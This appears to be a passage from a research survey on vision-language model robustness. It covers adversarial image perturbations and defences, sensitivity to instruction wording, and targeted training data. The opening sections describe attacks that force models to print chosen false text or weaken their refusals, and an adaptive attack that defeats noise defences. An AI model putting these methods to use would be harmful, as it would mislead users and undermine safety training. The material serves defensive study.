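The best defended model answered only 18.4% of the TextVQA questions correctly under the strongest attack, so it is hardly usable for reading documents that an attacker may have altered.

POPE tests whether models report objects that aren't in an image. The average F1 score was 86.4% with ordinary CLIP, 84.8% with the best defended model and 77.1% with FARE. These results support Malik and colleagues' claim that robust training "improves semantic grounding" only in comparison with FARE, since ordinary CLIP scored highest.

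### Can random noise undo an attack?

Retraining an encoder takes a lot of compute, so Malik and colleagues also tried adding random noise to each image just before an undefended LLaVA processed it. Its scores under attack rose from near zero to about the level of the robust models, and its scores on clean images barely changed.

In the simple linear model used earlier to explain attacks, random noise barely shifts the score, so it would leave an attack almost intact. The success of noise against strong attacks on real networks suggests that these attacks also depend on finely tuned combinations of pixel values, which noise can disrupt.

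Measurements of the visual features support this. Malik and colleagues compared the features of each attacked image with those of its clean original, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. For ordinary CLIP, adding noise raised the average similarity from 0.53 to 0.71, which means it moved the attacked features back towards the clean ones. The features of clean images moved much less. For the best defended model, the similarity was already about 0.95 without noise, which left little room for improvement.

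An attacker who expects noise can prepare for it. Instead of maximising the loss for one image, the program maximises the average loss over several noisy copies,

average over η of L(F(x + δ + η, q), y),

where η is the random noise. The result is a perturbation that still works after the noise changes. Malik and colleagues tried this too, and the noise still helped considerably. They nevertheless say that the protection does not extend to an attacker who has full knowledge of the defence and adapts to it. Averaging over a few noisy copies gives only a rough idea of the best direction, and an attacker with more time could use more copies and more steps.

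Noise therefore helps most when the attacker didn't know how the model would process the image. It can also make some models less accurate. In Tu and colleagues' test on 200 photographs, random noise tripled the share of objects that Qwen-VL-Chat missed.

### Does it help to warn the model?

Putting a warning in the prompt is an idea that takes even less effort. Malik and colleagues told the model that the image might be adversarially perturbed, or that it definitely was. They also tried putting a random string of characters or an irrelevant sentence before the request instead.

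Bhagwatkar and colleagues had earlier found that prompt changes helped against a weaker attack. Under the strongest 8/255 attack, such changes produced only marginal gains in models with an ordinary CLIP encoder. A warning in the prompt can make the language model rely less on its visual tokens, but it can't recover what the clean image showed. Prompt changes helped somewhat more when the encoder was robust, presumably because the tokens then still contained useful evidence.

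### What happens outside the training budget?

Results with larger budgets depend heavily on what counts as a successful attack. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA print exact sentences, such as a false claim about vaccines or a link to a website. At 4/255, all 150 attempts succeeded when LLaVA used the ordinary CLIP encoder, and none did when it used a FARE encoder trained at that budget. The attack took 10,000 steps per image, and with 500 it was much less successful even against ordinary CLIP.

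Two later studies disagree about how well FARE resists attacks at 8/255. Wang and colleagues' attack succeeded 1.7% of the time, while Malik and colleagues report that targeted attacks again became largely successful. The second study used twice as many steps, different target sentences and a version of FARE for larger images, any of which could explain the difference.

With perturbations of up to 16/255, Wang and colleagues got FARE to print the target sentence in 65.0% of attempts, and their own best model in 3.3%, or two attempts in 60. But stronger attacks still made their model describe the pictures less accurately. For the first two target sentences, its caption scores fell from 114 and 108 at 4/255 to 42 and 52 at 16/255.

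The published attacks on commercial models mostly use perturbations of 12/255 or 16/255 computed on other models. Defended encoders resist these transferred attacks better than attacks aimed directly at them. Malik and colleagues computed perturbations of 16/255 on five ordinary encoders and tested them on 100 images. Models with the AdvXLCLIP encoders identified the main object 10 to 12 percentage points more often than models with the next-best defence.

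An attacker can also compute perturbations on a defended encoder, such as FARE, and use them against other models. Perturbations of 8/255 computed on ordinary CLIP barely affected LLaVA with FARE, whose COCO caption score stayed at 114.1. Perturbations computed on FARE cut the score of LLaVA with ordinary CLIP to 44.9. This fits the idea that a robust encoder relies on patterns that other encoders also use, so an attack that changes those patterns works on them too.

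### Do the gains extend to other kinds of change?

Fog and low contrast hurt the defended models more than the undefended one. Malik and colleagues applied 15 common kinds of image damage at five levels of severity. The table shows how much of its score each model lost between the mildest and most severe levels, first for COCO captions and then for VQA-v2 questions.

| Damage | Ordinary CLIP | FARE | AdvXLCLIP-L |
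|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 14.5% / 7.8% | 84.3% / 21.0% | 60.8% / 17.8% |
| Low contrast | 31.2% / 13.3% | 94.0% / 30.7% | 94.9% / 37.0% |
| Snow | 13.6% / 6.9% | 50.2% / 19.5% | 22.7% / 7.5% |
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 33.9% / 19.2% | 55.7% / 23.8% | 31.2% / 14.8% |
| JPEG compression | 10.7% / 10.4% | 7.7% / 1.9% | 3.0% / −0.7% |

Adversarial pretraining helped with noise and compression, which make small changes to many pixels, much as an attack does. Fog and low contrast instead shrink the differences between neighbouring pixels. An encoder that has learned to ignore differences of a few brightness levels may also ignore real outlines when they are that faint. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. The measure leaves out any loss between the undamaged image and the mildest level of damage, so the models may differ by more or less than the table shows.

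Adversarial training can also make an encoder worse at classifying unusual photographs. Wang and colleagues tested encoders on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. OpenAI's CLIP classified 70.8% of them correctly and FARE 23.7%. On ImageNet-Sketch, accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 56.7%. Wang and colleagues suspect that FARE overfits to the photographs in ImageNet, since their own encoder, trained on far more varied images, scored 46.1% and 68.3% on the same two tests. Their encoder is also larger, so its higher score on sketches may have nothing to do with adversarial training.

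A robust encoder can stop an adversarial image from weakening a model's refusals, but it doesn't otherwise make the model better at refusing harmful requests. Without an attack, LLaVA complied with 12 of Schlarmann and colleagues' 40 harmful requests when it used ordinary CLIP and 13 when it used the robust encoder FARE. An image altered by up to 16/255 raised those numbers to 24 and 15.

Malik and colleagues ran a larger test with about 1,200 prompts meant to draw out toxic text. When the attack could change each colour value by up to 16/255 of the brightness range, ordinary CLIP gave 573 toxic answers, FARE 274 and their best model 196. At 128/255, FARE gave 626, more than the 541 from ordinary CLIP, while their best model gave 261. That limit is half the brightness range, so the attack may replace much of the picture.

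Many attacks have a goal other than making the model give wrong answers. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulate, only 20 are mainly about making the model's output incorrect. Another 21 are about getting around its safety training, 14 about taking control of its behaviour and 11 about corrupting the training itself. Adversarial training on perturbed images offers no obvious protection against poisoned training data or a harmful instruction written in plain text.

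Misleading words in an image can still fool adversarially trained models. When Wang and colleagues attacked their best models at 16/255, the perturbations seemed to contain visible fragments of the attacker's target sentence, apparently because subtler changes mostly no longer worked. The researchers suggest adding images with misleading text to the training data, but leave testing this to future work.

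## Does varying the form of training instructions help?

A model that correctly counts the cars in a photograph when asked "How many cars are there in the image?" may miscount them when asked to "state the number of cars visible". Training on more varied instructions usually makes a model less dependent on wording. But the evidence comes mostly from ordinary questions and doesn't show that this training helps with counterfactual clauses or panel layouts.

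"Diverse" training data can mean at least four things. The table shows how each would change a training example with the question "How many cars are there in the image?" and the answer "three".

| What varies | New training example |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Count the cars in this picture." Answer: "three" |
| Answer format | "How many cars are there? (A) two (B) three (C) four. Reply with the letter." Answer: "B" |
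| Task | "Draw a box around each car." Answer: three sets of coordinates |
| Image | The original question with a photograph of a car park. Answer: "eleven" |

Instruction-format diversity means varying how instructions are phrased and what format the answers take. Large datasets usually vary all four things at once, which makes it hard to tell which helped.

A new answer format may also change how a model processes a question more than a paraphrase does. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers replaced a model's internal vectors for the text and checked whether its answer followed the information in those vectors or in the image's. On questions about the relative position of two objects, the answer followed the text vectors in 92.9% to 98.0% of cases with the original wording, and in 86.5% to 97.0% with two rewordings. But switching between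 multiple-choice and open answers changed whether the model relied mainly on the text vectors or the image vectors to recognise objects.

### Measuring sensitivity to wording

Xu, Shen and Huang (2022), in *MultiInstruct*, proposed a measure of how much a model's performance depends on wording:

sensitivity = average over tasks t of (σₜ / μₜ).

Here μₜ is the model's mean score on task t across several equivalent instructions, and σₜ is the standard deviation of those scores.

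Suppose a model counts cars with accuracies of 60%, 62%, 58%, 61% and 59% under five wordings. The mean is 60% and the standard deviation is 1.4 points, so the ratio of standard deviation to mean is 2.4%. If the same model reads road signs with accuracies of 20%, 30%, 10%, 25% and 15%, the mean is 20%, the standard deviation is 7.1 points and the ratio is 35.4%. The model's sensitivity over the two tasks is the average of the two ratios, 18.9%.

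Because sensitivity is the spread divided by the mean, it falls when a model improves on average and the spread stays the same. A model that answers "yes" to everything also has a sensitivity of zero, so a low value is only good if the model is reasonably accurate.

### Five instructions instead of one

MultiInstruct is a collection of 62 tasks involving images, each with five instructions written by two experts. Xu and colleagues used it to train OFA, a 2022 model that handles words, images and box coordinates with a single vocabulary. They then tested the model on nine tasks that weren't in its training.

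In their controlled experiment, one version of OFA trained with one instruction per task and another with all five. The average score rose from 42.8 to 47.8, and sensitivity fell from 24.6% to 10.5%. The higher average explains little of that fall, because sensitivity would still have been about 22% if every task's score had risen in the same proportion and the spread hadn't changed.

This is good evidence that paraphrases help, because both versions learned the same tasks. But it compares only one instruction with five, so it can't show whether fifty would have been better.

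The scores for individual tasks show that wording still mattered a lot on some of them. On Grounded VQA, where the model has to answer with a region of the image, it averaged 47.2% with a standard deviation of 23.1 points. On two true/false tasks the standard deviation was only about one point, but the averages were 53.9% and 56.2%, barely above guessing. (Together, the task scores imply a sensitivity of about 14%, so the 10.5% may come from a different run.)

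Xu and colleagues also found that adding more groups of tasks raised scores and lowered sensitivity, though each group also added new examples and images. Training on text-only instructions alone hurt performance. The average score on visual entailment (judging whether a sentence follows from an image) fell from 41.9% to 14.9%. The text tokens also attended less to the image, so training a model to follow instructions can reduce its use of the image.

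### When do more templates stop helping?

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Scaling Effect of Instruction Templates for Training Multimodal Language Model*, tested many more instruction templates. A template is fixed wording with gaps for the question and the answer options. Their program generates about 15,000 templates by filling slots in 24 sentence patterns with synonyms. For example, a pattern whose three slots have 4, 5 and 6 synonyms would give 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 templates.

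Researchers applied 10, 100, 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 instruction templates to the same 665,000 training examples, keeping the tasks and images unchanged, and trained two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 on each version. They tested the models on 100 single-image, multiple-choice questions from each of five benchmarks.

The 7-billion-parameter model did best with 5,000 templates and the 13-billion-parameter model with 100. Average performance declined beyond those numbers. The table compares these two versions with models trained on the original data. Each cell gives average accuracy, then the average gap in points between the best and worst template, both calculated from the published scores.

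| Model and training data | Three common prompts | 100 templates from the program | 25 handwritten templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 49.6% / 9.8 | 48.7% / 17.8 | 48.6% / 14.2 |
| 7B, 5,000 templates | 54.1% / 6.2 | 53.8% / 13.8 | 54.6% / 6.5 |
| 13B, original | 54.1% / 5.8 | 54.5% / 13.8 | 53.8% / 11.0 |
| 13B, 100 templates | 53.6% / 7.4 | 55.6% / 11.8 | 56.4% / 8.6 |

The handwritten templates are the best test, because the program couldn't have produced them. On these, the smaller model gained 6 points, and the average gap between its best and worst templates fell by half, to 6.5 points. One of the five benchmark gaps in that average must be a mistake, since it is 2.55 points and a test with 100 questions can only give whole-number percentages. Without that benchmark, the average gap still falls from 14.0 to 7.5.

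The larger model gained less, and with the three common prompts it became slightly worse and more variable. Those prompts are close to what people usually type, so the extra templates may have helped this model little in practice.

Wang and colleagues infer that stronger models need fewer templates, but two model sizes are weak evidence for that. They also picked the best of six versions using the same kind of test they used to report the gains, which biases the results in favour of the chosen version. With 500 questions, a difference of one percentage point is only five questions.

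The results do show that 15,000 templates were no better than a moderate number. All 15,000 come from the same 24 patterns, so they are less varied than they sound. That could explain why the gains stopped, but not why performance fell.

### Why were InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 so different?

Tu and colleagues argue for large amounts of diverse training data by comparing two models with similar designs. InstructBLIP was trained on 13 image-and-text datasets, while MiniGPT-4's visual instruction tuning used only 3,500 examples. The table gives their counting accuracy on unusual photographs.

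| Model | Plain questions | Counterfactual questions |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna-7B) | 34.0% | 33.2% |
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna-7B) | 62.5% | 32.6% |
| MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna-13B) | 31.4% | 42.3% |
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna-13B) | 51.5% | 33.4% |

On plain questions, InstructBLIP did far better than the MiniGPT-4 model with the same language model. But InstructBLIP's training data also contained many more examples, a wider range of tasks and, according to Tu and colleagues, better annotations. Any of these could explain the difference, and so could training on datasets of similar questions. The comparison therefore provides very little evidence about the effect of varying the form of the instructions.

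InstructBLIP still scored higher overall on the counterfactual questions, but only because of the yes/no questions, where the correct answer was always "no". Its advantage disappeared on the other counterfactual questions. Even with training on a much larger and more varied dataset, it apparently didn't learn to handle a stated change to a count.

Varying the form of training instructions may not have made InstructBLIP less sensitive to wording either. *EmoVIT* (2024) used Xu and colleagues' measure on three collections of emotional images and found InstructBLIP more sensitive than BLIP-2, the model it was built from. But that test used only two wordings, and BLIP-2 could have scored well by giving the same answers regardless of the question.

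### The case for consistent formats

Some researchers working on text-only models recommend making instruction formats more alike. In *Exploring Format Consistency for Instruction Tuning*, Liang, Tian and colleagues (2023) trained a language model on a collection of more than 1,600 tasks that share one layout, typically a definition of the task followed by solved examples. They then tested it on four other collections, in which some instructions are little more than a keyword.

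With the test instructions unchanged, the model gave exactly the right answer 4.6% of the time. Using simple rules to rearrange the instructions into the training layout raised this to 34.3%, and having GPT-3.5 rewrite them raised it to 36.3%.

Part of that gain may come from added examples rather than the change in format. In one case the paper describes, the rules filled the space for solved examples with real ones from the other collection, so the rearranged instructions included examples that the originals lacked.

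The experiment also supports using varied formats, because practice on a huge range of tasks hadn't prepared the model for a new layout. When Liang and colleagues instead unified the formats within the training data, the gains were smaller. Converting every instruction to the training format makes sense for a developer who writes all the prompts. If users write their own, the developer has to convert them automatically, which sometimes changes their meaning.

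For answers, consistency may be more useful than variety. Jing, Fei and Lu (2025), in *Bridging Writing Manner Gap in Visual Instruction Tuning by Creating LLM-aligned Instructions*, had LLaVA-1.5's language model rewrite the answers, but not the questions, in 158,000 training conversations to match its usual style. The 7-billion-parameter version improved on all 12 visual benchmarks, usually by less than three points. The paper reports that the 13-billion-parameter version improved on 10, but the published scores show seven gains, three ties and two losses.

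These benchmarks didn't test whether the model became more tolerant of new wording. A developer could still vary the questions while keeping the answers in one style.

### Can training on one instruction be enough?

Ordinary fine-tuning can make models less sensitive to the form of instructions, even when the training instructions don't vary. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026), Choi trained language models to judge whether a passage answers a search query. The models and tasks were text-only, so the results may not apply to multimodal models.

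Each training run used one fixed instruction, and the test used ten paraphrases that didn't appear in training. Choi measured sensitivity as the standard deviation of a ranking score that runs from 0 to 1, without dividing by the mean.

| Model | Before training | After training with a short instruction | After training with a detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
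| Qwen3-4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |

The two smaller models became much less sensitive whichever instruction they trained on. For the largest model, neither instruction produced a statistically reliable change, but the difference between the two instructions was reliable. Gemma-2-9B showed a weaker difference in the same direction, and Mistral-7B didn't show it.

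A fall in sensitivity after training on many templates doesn't prove that the variety caused it. The experiment needs a comparison model trained on the same data with one template, as in MultiInstruct.

The measured change in sensitivity also depends on how answers are scored. On a set of shopping searches, Qwen3-8B's sensitivity rose after training from 0.0121 to 0.0141 or 0.0171 when the model wrote its answers freely. When Choi instead took whichever label the model gave a higher probability, sensitivity went from 0.0136 to 0.0119 or 0.0138. Badly formatted answers can't explain the difference, because more than 99% of the written answers were valid labels.

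### Are newer multimodal models still sensitive?

*Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) tested ten multimodal models on the same multiple-choice questions with 61 different prompts. Accuracy changed by up to 15% for some prompts and models. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were more sensitive to the prompt than the open models.

However, not all of these prompts were equivalent. One told the model to act as a careless student who overlooks visual details, and another gave option A a 25% chance of being correct. A model that follows the first prompt should do worse, so some of the commercial models' sensitivity may come from following instructions well.

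Models that control robots can be very sensitive to small changes in wording. In *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026), the robot model π0.5 succeeded 100% of the time when told to "fire up the stove" but 6% of the time when told to "turn on the stove", with 50 trials for each.

The same researchers trained another robot model, π0, on rephrased instructions and tested it on 12 held-out tasks. An automatic search through 48 phrasings per task still found some that worked significantly better than the standard instruction. Choosing the best of 48 favours lucky results unless new trials confirm them, but wording seems to matter even after this training.

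### Does tolerance of new wording carry over?

Neither of the controlled template experiments reports separate results for counterfactual instructions or multi-panel images. Wang and colleagues removed every question with more than one image.

There is good reason to doubt that the benefit carries over to counterfactuals. Training on paraphrases rewards a model for ignoring differences in wording, because a paraphrase leaves the correct answer unchanged. But a counterfactual clause usually changes the answer, so a model that ignores it will usually get the question wrong.

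*PARC* (Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this distinction on 22 multimodal models. Some changes only reworded a question, while others reversed its meaning, such as changing "Which animal has longer fur?" to "Which animal has shorter fur?" The models had the most trouble when the meaning changed.

The comparison required a correction for guessing, because reversing a question can make it easier to guess. If a question has three options and one correct answer, guessing scores 33%. Adding "not" can make the other two options correct, so guessing scores 67%. Schmalfuss and colleagues therefore measured how far a model had moved from chance towards a perfect score:

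adjusted score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance).

A model that scores 70% on the original questions and 80% on the negated ones would have adjusted scores of 0.55 and 0.40, so it would be worse at the negated ones. On one benchmark, the models looked better at negated questions until the researchers made this adjustment.

Models from the same family tended to have similar sensitivities, and the InternVL2 family was the most reliable. Schmalfuss and colleagues take this as a hint that training data matters, but models in a family usually also share much of their design.

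The closest evidence on changes to the image again comes from robots. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested models on reworded instructions and on visual changes, and the models ranked differently on the two tests. Average scores differed even between two tests of wording (84.3% and 70.9%). A robot model that does well on one set of paraphrases may therefore do worse on another, and its score is a poor guide to how it will handle a changed scene.

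Training on varied instruction templates might help a multimodal model understand phrases such as "the picture in the top left". It wouldn't give that picture more pixels, and there is no obvious way it would stop the neighbouring pictures from interfering. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same images and answers, one with a single template and one with several hundred, and comparing them on C-VQA and MultipanelVQA.

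## Can data built around a known failure repair it?

Developers who know that a model relies on a shortcut can build training examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. For example, if a model says "yes" whatever the image shows, they can add questions about absent objects, for which the correct answer is "no". Training on such examples usually works on new examples of the same failure. It works less reliably on other questions, and it can teach the model a new shortcut.

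### Questions about things that aren't there

*Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced LRV-Instruction, an early dataset of this kind. GPT-4 wrote its 400,000 examples from Visual Genome photographs, which come with many short captions tied to boxes in the image.

Suppose the captions for a street photograph mention a woman in a grey coat and a parked car. A positive instruction might ask about the coat. GPT-4 also writes negative instructions, which contain one of three kinds of mistake:

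- An absent object, as in "Describe the hot-air balloon above the street."
- A real object with a false detail, as in "What is the woman in the pink shirt holding?"
- A false fact, such as the wrong name for a landmark.

The training answer corrects the question's false premise, for instance by pointing out that there is no balloon. Because GPT-4 works from the captions, it may treat an object as absent just because the captions don't mention it.

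The researchers trained mPLUG-Owl, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on LRV-Instruction in place of LLaVA's instruction data. The table shows the model's accuracy on POPE's yes/no questions about objects.

| Absent objects in the questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52% | 86% |
| Common in the image collection | 57% | 73% |
| Often found with objects in the picture | 60% | 65% |

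Before the training, the model answered "yes" to almost every question, and always answering "yes" would score 50%. The training mostly fixed this when the absent object was chosen at random. But the score rose only five points when the absent object would have suited the scene, like a fork beside a plate, so the model probably still guessed from context.

The negative instructions may not account for all of the improvement, because the new data also covered more kinds of tasks. Accuracy on GQA, a set of ordinary questions about images, rose from 41% to 64%.

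### How many negative examples does a model need?

Liu, Lin and colleagues also varied the ratio of positive to negative training examples, then tested the model with yes/no questions. After training on positive examples alone, it got nearly all the positive questions right and fewer than 10% of the negative ones. Training on negative examples alone reversed the pattern, and the model got only 10% of the positive questions right.

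With two positive examples for each negative one, accuracy was 95% on positive questions and between 50% and 60% on negative ones. With equal numbers, accuracy was 92% on positive questions and more than 80% on negative ones. With two negative examples for each positive one, accuracy on positive questions fell to 87%, while accuracy on negative questions stayed above 80%.

It makes sense that an even split between "yes" and "no" answers worked best, because it gives the least reward for ignoring the image. A model that always gives the more common answer is right 50% of the time with an even split, and more often with any other split.

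The best ratio depends on the task, though. *FinRAG-12B* (2026) describes a text-only system for banks that should decline to answer when the documents it retrieves don't contain enough information. Its developers tried shares of negative examples from 10% to 30% and got the best results with 22%. Above 26%, the system declined too many questions it could have answered.

### Do newer models learn when to refuse?

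In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) trained three newer open models on 10,000 examples from MoHoBench, a benchmark of questions that the accompanying image can't answer. The questions have a false premise, are too vague, depend on missing context or ask for a subjective judgement. The researchers tested the models on 900 new questions about 176 new images.

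The table shows how often the models refused. The instruction in the third column told the original model to refuse if the image didn't contain enough evidence. The last column gives the higher of the rates measured with and without that instruction.

| Model | Original | Original, with instruction | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned: replies that both refuse and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 40.9% | 87.7% | 30.8% |
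| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 65.4% | 90.3% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 65.0% | 94.9% | 17.7% |

Fine-tuning had a much larger effect than the instruction. Mixed replies, such as saying that the image doesn't show someone's job and then guessing "teacher", are hardly successful refusals, but the increase remained when the researchers left them out.

The training method mattered too. DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies, raised Qwen's refusal rate to 88.7% but the larger InternVL model's to only 31.1%.

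The trained models hadn't learned to refuse everything. None of them refused to describe any of the 176 images, and their scores on MMMU, a benchmark of exam-style questions, changed by at most about two points, none of the changes being statistically clear. However, Suresh and colleagues didn't test ordinary open questions about the same images, such as the colour of a visible car. The training set seems to have contained only unanswerable questions. If so, nothing in it discouraged the models from refusing ordinary ones too.

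### Pairs that differ in one detail

CLIP can often match a picture of a child holding a remote control to its caption by recognising only the child, because the other pictures in the batch are unrelated. In *COCO-Counterfactuals*, Le, Lal and Howard (2023) built pairs that remove this shortcut. A "counterfactual" here is a slightly altered copy of an example.

One example starts with the caption "A small child lounges with a remote in his hand." A program hides one noun at a time and has a language model suggest replacements, such as "toy" for "remote". The program then keeps the captions whose meaning is close, but not too close, to the original and picks the one that reads most naturally.

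An image generator, Stable Diffusion, then draws both captions. It shares some of its internal attention patterns between the two drawings, so the child and the room stay much the same. The program generates 100 pairs of images, discards those that fit their captions badly, and keeps the pair with the highest

cos( T(c′) − T(c), I(x′) − I(x) ).

Here T is CLIP's vector for a caption (c or c′) and I is its vector for an image (x or x′). The score is high when the change in the image matches the change in the caption. If both examples are in the same training batch, CLIP has to tell the remote from the toy to find the right caption, because recognizing the child is no longer enough.

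The finished dataset has 34,820 images with captions. When annotators chose between the two captions for each image, they picked the intended one 73% of the time. The generator often left out an object or a detail. In other cases both captions were true, as when "kids" became "girls". Leaving the misjudged images out of the training data made almost no difference.

### Do the pairs help with real photographs?

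Le and colleagues trained three models that match images with captions, using either counterfactual pairs or the same amount of real COCO data, then tested them on pairs kept out of training. Each score below is the average of how often the right match was among the top one, five and ten results.

| Model | Before training | Real COCO data | Counterfactual pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 71.3% | 77.0% | 83.1% |
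| BridgeTower | 55.2% | 66.7% | 76.7% |
| FLAVA | 66.6% | 71.8% | 77.1% |

Training on the counterfactual pairs clearly worked better on this test than training on real data. But the same generator produced the training and test images, so some of the gain may come from the model learning the generator's style.

The advantage nearly vanished on Flickr30k, a collection of real photographs. CLIP scored 89.1% whether it was trained on 13,928 real examples or on the same number with half of them generated. Adding 20,894 generated examples to the full real set raised the score to only 89.5%. Le and colleagues didn't try adding generated images without altered copies, so that small gain may have come from the extra data rather than the pairing.

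In image classification, the gains depended on which objects the program had swapped. CLIP gained 2.5 points on CIFAR-100, whose categories matched a swapped object in 3,446 cases, but lost 1.0 point on Food101, which had only 28 matches. CLIP seems to learn the particular distinctions in the pairs, and this program swaps only nouns. Pairs that differ in the number of an animal's legs, like those in CounterCount, would better suit the counting failures described earlier.

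### Building multi-image questions from single photographs

Das and colleagues found that models struggle to combine evidence from several images, so they built training data to target that failure from OpenImages, a collection of photographs with labelled objects. Suppose one photograph has two labelled dogs, another has one and three have none. A program can pair all five with the question "How many dogs are there in the images?" and add up the labels to get the answer, three. A model that uses only one of the dog photographs will answer "one" or "two", so training penalises that shortcut.

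The same labels also provide questions about which object is in every image, which is in only a minority of them, and which members of a category appear in any of them. The program produced about 198,000 examples with up to ten images each. The researchers mixed these with about 580,000 multi-image examples from LLaVA-OneVision's original training data, then used the mixture to train versions of LLaVA-OneVision that had previously been trained only on single images.

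They also tried masking, which blocks attention between different images in the deeper layers. Each cell below gives two average scores, the first on the four MIMIC tasks and the second on six public multi-image benchmarks, including MuirBench.

| Model size | Published LLaVA-OneVision | New training, no masking | New training with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.4% / 39.3% | 45.5% / 42.7% | 49.4% / 41.2% |
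| 1.5 billion | 29.8% / 42.8% | 54.7% / 46.2% | 46.4% / 43.0% |
| 7 billion | 54.0% / 54.2% | not tested | 63.8% / 57.1% |

The 63.8% reported for the largest model is probably a small error, because its four task scores average 63.5%. The model's MuirBench score rose from 41.7% to 51.3%, but its average gain on the other five public benchmarks was only 1.5 points.

Without masking, the two smaller models gained 19 and 25 points on MIMIC, so most of the improvement must come from the training. The contribution of the 198,000 new examples is less clear, because the researchers didn't train a model on the other 580,000 alone.

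### Why block attention between images?

The model can still compare images when attention between them is blocked, because the mask applies only to visual tokens. The question and answer tokens can draw on every image, so the comparison can happen there. In the smallest model, the mask covers only the last 12 of 24 layers, which leaves visual tokens free to exchange information between images in the first 12.

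Masking may help by reducing leakage between images, which could otherwise make the model count the same dogs twice. The layer tests fit this explanation. The smallest model scored 50.9% at finding the odd one out with the last 12 layers masked, 28.8% with the first 12 masked and 20.9% with all layers masked, so some exchange between images in the early layers seems useful.

The evidence that masking improves accuracy is weak. Masking raised the smallest model's MIMIC score by 3.9 points but lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's by 8.3, and both did worse on the public benchmarks. The masked models used LoRA, while the unmasked ones in the table used full fine-tuning, so the mask may not have caused the differences. In the layer tests, masking the last 12 layers raised the smallest model's counting score from 32.0% to 35.8% but lowered its score for naming the shared object from 70.0%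 to 68.9%.

Masking saves computation. Ten images of 730 tokens each give about 53 million pairs of visual tokens, and only 5.3 million of those pairs are within a single image. Das and colleagues report an 81% saving for the smallest model, but their formula describes one masked layer. With half the layers masked, the saving across the language model would be closer to 40%.

### Training on one task can damage another

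Das and colleagues also trained the smallest model on one task at a time.

| Training | Shared object | Counting | Odd one out | Listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published model | 44.7% | 29.7% | 8.3% | 22.8% |
| Shared object only | 73.7% | 32.0% | 3.7% | 30.7% |
| Counting only | 35.8% | 39.4% | 12.2% | 20.7% |
| Odd one out only | 34.4% | 31.8% | 53.6% | 31.1% |
| Listing only | 46.0% | 29.3% | 11.1% | 28.3% |
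| All four tasks | 68.5% | 37.8% | 41.0% | 34.5% |

Training the model to name the object found in every image raised that score from 44.7% to 73.7%, but cut its odd-one-out score from 8.3% to 3.7%. This is probably because the two questions are worded alike. One template is "Which class is common in these images?" and another is "Which class is odd one out in these images?" If the answer to every training question is the shared object, the model can learn to name it regardless of the question's exact wording, and that answer is always wrong for odd-one-out questions.

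Training on all four tasks largely avoids this conflict, because the model has to use the question to determine which object to name. However, it scored lower on the shared-object and odd-one-out tasks than with specialised training.

Training on listing slightly lowered the counting score and raised the shared-object score by only 1.3 points, although Das and colleagues write that it improved all the other tasks. Training on either of the two object-naming tasks improved listing more than training on listing itself did. Practice in answering with object names may have helped, though the experiment doesn't test this.

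Skills also didn't always carry over to the same task in another benchmark. After training on all four tasks without masking, the smallest model counted better on MIMIC, but its score on MuirBench's counting questions went from 20.9% to 20.5%, about the same as guessing. The largest model's score on those questions rose from 24.8% to 35.9%.

Some scores fell. The largest model lost 1.3 points on MMT, one of the public benchmarks, and 1.6 on MIMIC's listing task, even though it had trained on listing. With masking, the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 37.7% to 30.6% on MIRB. All these benchmarks test questions about several images, so they don't show whether performance also fell on ordinary questions about one photograph.

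### What should a held-out test contain?

Testing on new photographs isn't enough to show that training has repaired a failure. MIMIC's test images come from COCO and its composed training images from OpenImages, but the same program built both sets of questions around the same four tasks, so a model can score higher by learning patterns in the questions. For example, MIMIC's main counting test seems to use only totals of two, three or four. A model that had learned to expect these totals could guess about a third of the answers correctly, and the smallest model scored only 37.8% after training.

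A better test would leave one task out of training and reword the others. It might include finding the photographs with more dogs than cats, which requires the same skills but has no template in the training data. Questions with nearly identical wording should sometimes need opposite answers, so that a model can't succeed by always naming the shared object or always refusing. For negative instructions, the test should include questions about both present and absent objects in the same photograph, and the absent objects should be ones that would suit the scene. For counterfactual pairs, the test should use real photographs.

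The test also needs a comparison model trained on the same number of ordinary examples, and a check on tasks unrelated to the repair. Some test inputs should be harder than the training inputs. The main counting results for the trained models use seven images, while the original failure was most severe with about 35. MIMIC already contains those longer questions, so testing the trained models on them would require no new data.
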